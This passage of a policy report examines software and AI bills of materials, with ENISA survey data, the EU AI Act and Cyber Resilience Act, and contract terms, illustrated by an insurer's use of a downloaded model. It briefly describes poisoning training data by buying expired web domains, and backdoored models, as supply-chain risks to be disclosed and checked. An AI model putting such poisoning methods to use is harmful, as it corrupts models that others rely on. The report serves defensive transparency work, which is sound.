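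*Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane and colleagues, 2026) tested five popular generators on programs with known contents, written in six languages. The generators were good at finding packages installed through a package manager, but missed almost all code added while a program is being built or run.

Official definitions of a component conflict. As Reichmann and colleagues read them, a service that a program calls through an API is a component under the 2021 US executive order but not under BSI's guideline. Two careful suppliers could therefore disagree about whether the insurer's embedding service belongs on the list. The researchers' own definition covers only third-party executable code, so it could leave out a file of weights in a safe format, as CISA's rules could.

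Log4Shell is the usual evidence that SBOMs speed up a response. Companies with SBOMs reportedly found the flawed package within hours, while others took weeks. This is plausible, but companies that kept SBOMs in 2021 were probably better organised and might have been quicker anyway. CISA also claims a significant improvement in response time, but gives no figure. Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison, although one would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same systems, provide SBOMs to only one group, and time how long each group takes to find a named package.

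### The evidence on AIBOMs

There is even less evidence for AIBOMs. Researchers have measured how well software can generate them, but apparently not whether having one helps anyone respond faster.

Erfan and colleagues also scored their Hugging Face AIBOMs for completeness, and the average was 54.31 out of 100. Of the 100 points, 20 are for basic fields such as a format version and a serial number, which every AIBOM had. The lowest score was 46.6. In the category for model-card information, which includes datasets, evaluation and limitations, the average was only 19.5%. A customer who accepted any score above 50 would have passed at least three-quarters of these models.

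A developer can make a fuller record while training a model. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that collects information from a project's code and training software, then has a language model write the descriptions. In a test on eight open-source projects, the tool's own developers rated 59% of the 124 resulting fields as perfect and 32% as good. The rest had substantial gaps or factual errors. The insurer could use such a tool to record its own fine-tuning, provided someone checked the text, but it couldn't run the tool on Larkmoor's training.

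### What the insurer could look up

Suppose the insurer's Python serving stack included LiteLLM. On the day of the March attack, its security team could have searched the SBOM for the two malicious versions. If the SBOM matched what was running, the team would have known within minutes whether it was using either version and which system to disconnect. It would still have had to check whether the malware had sent any passwords out.

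Scanners can check an SBOM against shared databases of known flaws, but there seems to be no widely used equivalent for poisoned models and datasets, so even a perfect AIBOM would have little to be checked against. The insurer can't use one to look up whether Larkmoor's model has a backdoor unless somebody has already found a backdoor in that model or one of its ancestors.

Suppliers of software can also send a short machine-readable notice, called a VEX document, that lists a product as affected by a flaw, not affected, fixed or under investigation. In ENISA's survey, 76% of respondents rated such information critical or important. Larkmoor could send similar notices about data. If researchers found a poisoned dataset, Larkmoor could state that none of its models had trained on it. The insurer would get the fact it needed without Larkmoor having to publish its sources.

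### The suppliers' case against disclosure

Many developers object that their training data are trade secrets. That is a reasonable defence of a recipe, such as how much weight each source gets and how staff filtered it, but a poor reason to withhold a parent model's name or a file's hash, since neither gives a rival much to copy. Cursor eventually named the base of Composer 2 without disclosing the details of its own training. Dataset names are a harder case, because finding a good private source can take a lot of work.

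Suppliers can protect such facts without ignoring questions about them. CISA wants an SBOM's author to give recipients a way to ask about redacted security information. It also lets customers treat a list as incomplete if the author withholds essential data. The same rules would suit AIBOMs. They wouldn't force Larkmoor to reveal anything, but the insurer could count Larkmoor's silence against it when comparing models.

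Suppliers also complain about the burden. In ENISA's survey, 28% of respondents saw SBOMs as a mandatory burden, rising to 36% among large organisations. Small firms claimed mature adoption more often than large ones did, at 23% of microenterprises and 25% of small enterprises compared with 6% of large enterprises. This offers limited reassurance that small firms can cope, because selling SBOM tools or services was the microenterprises' second most common connection with SBOMs. A better reply is that the supplier makes a list once for each release, whereas without one every customer has to repeat the investigation. Customers could reduce the burden further by all asking for the same fields.

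The objection that a list might also help attackers find targets is weak for software packages. An attacker with a new flaw can try it on every server within reach, which is easier than collecting lists. Without lists, defenders take longer to find out whether they are exposed.

The argument that disclosure helps attackers is stronger for data sources. Carlini and colleagues showed that somebody can buy an expired web domain and change what the next developer downloads from it. A complete list of the domains a developer uses would help an attacker decide which ones to buy, especially if the developer planned to collect the data again. Recording a hash of each file would reduce the danger. The developer could also show the list to customers under a confidentiality agreement. CISA similarly allows limits on who receives an SBOM, but says these shouldn't prevent authorised recipients from sharing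 it with each other or loading it into trusted security tools.

### Two routes to disclosure

Friedman and Leiserson describe two ways for governments and customers to get more disclosure. In the first, which they call the supply side, developers, customers, researchers and officials would agree on the minimum fields of an AIBOM. Toolmakers could then build for one list instead of several. But nobody yet has to use the list, so the discussion could go on for years or lose the people whose support it needs.

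In the second, the demand side, a law or contract would first require suppliers to know what is in their products, without prescribing a format or obliging them to hand over the list. The payment-card industry's security standard already requires the companies it covers to keep an inventory of their bespoke and custom software and the third-party components inside it. Friedman and Leiserson would extend the inventory to models and data, including a record of what the supplier doesn't know.

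When a new risk became public, suppliers would also have to use the inventory to work out whether it affected their product and what to do about it. They could also have to answer specific questions from customers. For example, a European company might ask whether a model's training data was collected outside the reach of data-protection law. It could accept a signed statement or an outside assessment instead of a full list of sources. Friedman and Leiserson compare this to a US law under which government contractors must certify that they don't use hardware components from three Chinese companies.

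Suppliers could start on this immediately, but customers would have to trust that the inventory existed and was good enough. Friedman and Leiserson think contract law and penalties for false claims would help if the requirements were clear, but they recognise that customers would still have to question their suppliers after each new threat. If a dataset turned out to be poisoned, the insurer would be asking Larkmoor about it at the same time as everyone else who used Larkmoor's models. If the insurer had its own copy of the inventory, it could search it right away.

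Friedman and Leiserson therefore want to use both routes, with a timetable that ends in an AIBOM requirement. Their model legislation gives officials 540 days to settle the minimum fields and another 180 days to put them into procurement rules, about two years in all. Suppliers would keep inventories in the meantime. This order makes sense because a supplier can't disclose what it never recorded, and early inventories would show which fields are practical.

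It doesn't solve the insurer's hardest case, though. The insurer downloaded Larkmoor's model from a hub and has no contract with Larkmoor that would entitle it to an answer. A hub could help by requiring uploaders to name a base model or state that there isn't one, much as Maven Central requires signatures. Some uploaders would give false answers, but none could leave the field blank.

### The law in December 2026

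Most of the relevant laws give regulators more information than deployers, and some of the main duties haven't started.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | What the supplier must record | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Due to apply from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products | Design, software components, training data and its provenance, tests | Regulators; deployers get instructions for use |
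| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Applies to new models since 2 August 2025; older ones have until 2 August 2027 | A summary of training content, plus fuller documentation for many models | Anyone can read the summary; regulators and companies building on the model can get further information |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | SBOM duty applies from 11 December 2027 | A machine-readable SBOM | Regulators on request; customers if the manufacturer agrees |
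| UK code of practice and ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | An inventory, a threat analysis, and documentation of data and models | Deployers should receive the developer's documentation |
| US federal procurement | Each agency decides whether to require an SBOM | Whatever the contract specifies | The agency buying the system |

Annex IV of the AI Act, which sets out the documentation for high-risk systems, covers much of what would go into an AIBOM, but Friedman and Leiserson point out that the Act doesn't specifically require one. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. Even once these duties apply, they probably won't help the insurer, because the Act's high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but doesn't mention motor claims.

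The duties on general-purpose models, which include most large language models, are more useful to the insurer. The European Commission's template for the public summary asks developers to describe their main data sources. For data collected from the web, most developers must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. The insurer could check the summary for a large source it distrusted, but a small site with 250 poisoned pages probably wouldn't appear.

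Companies that build a system on a general-purpose model are also entitled to documentation covering the type and provenance of the model's data. The Act exempts many models released under a free and open-source licence from this requirement. If Larkmoor's model qualified for the exemption, the insurer would be entitled to less information about a model it had downloaded than about a closed one it used through an API.

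The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers will have to keep an SBOM up to date and include it in their technical documentation, but they need not publish it, as ENISA explains. The SBOM need cover only top-level dependencies, as under the 2021 American minimum. The Act's duty to report flaws may help the insurer sooner. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to tell the authorities and affected users about flaws that attackers are exploiting.

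The British government's 2025 code of practice for AI security covers deployers in more detail. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into the standard EN 304 223. Under both documents, developers and the organisations operating AI systems should keep an inventory of their assets and analyse threats, including AI-specific attacks such as poisoning. Developers should also give operators documentation that covers the sources of training data. Neither document is legally binding on its own, but a customer can require compliance in a contract.

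In January 2026, the US Office of Management and Budget withdrew its government-wide rule on software suppliers' security attestations, leaving each agency to set its own requirements. Agencies can still ask for an SBOM. Under separate guidance from December 2025, they should also obtain model, system or data cards when they buy language models. A private company benefits from these rules only if suppliers choose to give it the documents they prepare for the government.

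### What a contract can require

A deployer can ask for much more in a contract than the law gives it, but few do so consistently. In ENISA's survey, only 10% of respondents had made SBOMs mandatory in supplier contracts, while 37% included them case by case.

Lawyers at Foley, in an article on Mondaq, suggest contract terms for manufacturers that buy AI. In their example, an inspection tool starts missing defects after its vendor updates the model. Without records of what changed, the manufacturer can't tell whether the cause is poor performance, an attack or a supplier it had never heard of. They recommend that the contract specify the contents of the AIBOM and require the vendor to update it after retraining or changing an important dataset. The vendor would also have to warn customers of significant changes before they reach live systems and report compromised components. It would promise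 that the records are materially accurate and complete, and allow an audit if faulty records contribute to a failure.

Vendors can provide this information only if their suppliers give it to them, so the lawyers also want vendors to pass the same duties down to subcontractors. For facts that a vendor won't disclose directly, they suggest an outside security review, disclosure to a limited group, or escrow, in which a third party holds the information and releases it under agreed conditions. They warn that a vendor's own statement may not be strong enough evidence in a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation.

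A company without specialist lawyers could start from published contract language, such as the model contract in the SBOM guide from METI, Japan's economy ministry. Friedman and Leiserson offer a shorter clause, which requires an inventory of software, models, datasets, retrieval resources, tools and services. The inventory must be good enough for the supplier to assess quickly whether a new security problem affects the system.

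The insurer could ask the embedding provider to name its model and give 60 days' notice before replacing it. That would leave time to test the new model and convert the document index. The labelling contractor could agree to record who or what chose each label and to get permission before passing claims to freelancers. A large provider may refuse to change its standard terms for one insurer. The insurer would then have to decide whether a competitor's better disclosure justified switching.

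Larkmoor has made the insurer no promises beyond those in the model's licence. The insurer could look for a paid, supported version of the model, from Larkmoor or a hosting company, and negotiate a right to answers in the contract. A hosting company could pass on only what Larkmoor had told it, so the insurer should ask to see that before it signs.
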